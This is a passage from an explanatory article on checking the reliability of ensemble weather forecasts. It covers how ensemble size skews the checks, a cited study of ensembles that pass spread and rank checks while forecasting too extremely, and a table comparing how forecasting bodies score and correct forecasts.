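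Plots of error against spread flatten for the same reason, so a centre with 20 members can look worse than one with 50 even if its model is equally good. Ensemble size can also affect corrections. Suppose the predictable signal has a variance of 0.2 and the ensemble 0.8. The best multiplier for the ensemble mean is then 0.71 with ten members and 0.93 with 50. A service that fits its correction to ten-member re-forecasts, as the Belgian one does, may therefore shrink the mean of a larger live ensemble too much.

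### Ensembles that pass every usual check

The checks on spread and rank can also pass an ensemble that is badly wrong. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that the expected difference between an ensemble's variance and its mean squared error, after correction for ensemble size, is

$$-(\text{mean bias})^2+(\text{excess variance})-2\,(\text{excess covariance}).$$

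Excess variance is how much more each member varies over the whole record than the real weather does. Excess covariance is how much more closely the members vary with one another than with the real weather. All three terms are zero for a reliable ensemble, but in an unreliable one they can cancel each other out.

In one of their simulations, the weather has a variance of 1 and each ensemble member has a variance of 4. The covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the weather. The variance within the ensemble is 4 − 3.3 = 0.7. With many members, the squared error of the ensemble mean is 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8, which is also 0.7. The rank histogram is flat, and Hersbach's reliability term is close to zero for ensembles of this kind.

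When the ensemble mean is 3 units above normal, the weather is on average only 1.6 above. Multiplying the ensemble mean by 1.8/3.3 would reduce the squared error from 0.70 to 0.02, so nearly all the error comes from forecasts that are too extreme. A reliability diagram for extreme events reveals this, as does a plot of outcomes against the ensemble mean. Sorting the forecasts by spread wouldn't, because the true spread is the same on every occasion.

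Someone who misreads the checks may also choose the wrong repair. In another simulation, the members again vary twice as much as the weather, but the correlation between two members equals that between a member and the weather, at 0.9. The ensemble's variance is 0.4 and its squared error 1.0, so it appears to need more spread. The table compares two repairs, with the expected CRPS calculated for a large ensemble:

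| Version | Ensemble variance | Mean squared error | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Random noise added to each member | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Every departure from normal halved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Adding noise satisfies the spread check and flattens the rank histogram, but it improves the CRPS only slightly, to the level of a climatological forecast. Halving the departures also satisfies both checks and lowers the CRPS by more than two thirds. It does this by reducing the spread, which had seemed too small. Forecasters can use the CRPS to identify halving as the better repair only if they try it.

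Dirkson and Buehner examined two summer months of five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member global ensemble. Over the south-eastern United States, the forecasts generally varied too much, but the spread matched the error once the researchers had removed the average bias, and the rank histogram was nearly flat. The ensemble still gave too high a probability to temperatures in the top 5 per cent.

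They propose checking the mean bias, the excess variance and the difference between the two correlations separately at each place. The member-by-member method already adjusts both the total variance and the spread, so its conditions would rule out both simulated ensembles.

### What the practices share

| Body | What decides | What diagnoses | Response to unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre | CRPS and other headline scores | Spread against error, reliability diagrams | Adjust the model in a later upgrade |
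| Met Office | Ranked probability skill score | Reliability diagrams | Relabel before blending |
| Belgian service | CRPS | Reliability part of the CRPS | Correct each member |
| COVID-19 hub | Weighted interval score | Interval coverage | Leave it to the teams |
| McInerney and colleagues | A shortlist on several measures | Reliability is one of the deciding measures | Drop methods that a rival beats |
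| Tournaments | A proper score | Calibration curves, where published | Leave it to the entrants |

Most of these bodies score the forecasts, use a reliability check to find faults, correct those faults if they control the forecasts, and then score the forecasts again. Hubs and tournaments can't correct the forecasts themselves, so they depend on entrants to act on the results.

Only the hydrologists' shortlist can retain a method for its reliability when a single score would reject it. None of the other bodies adds a reliability penalty to the score that decides its ranking. The weather services can usually correct unreliability directly because they have long records of past forecasts, but a tournament entrant with a few dozen resolved questions has much less data for learning a correction.
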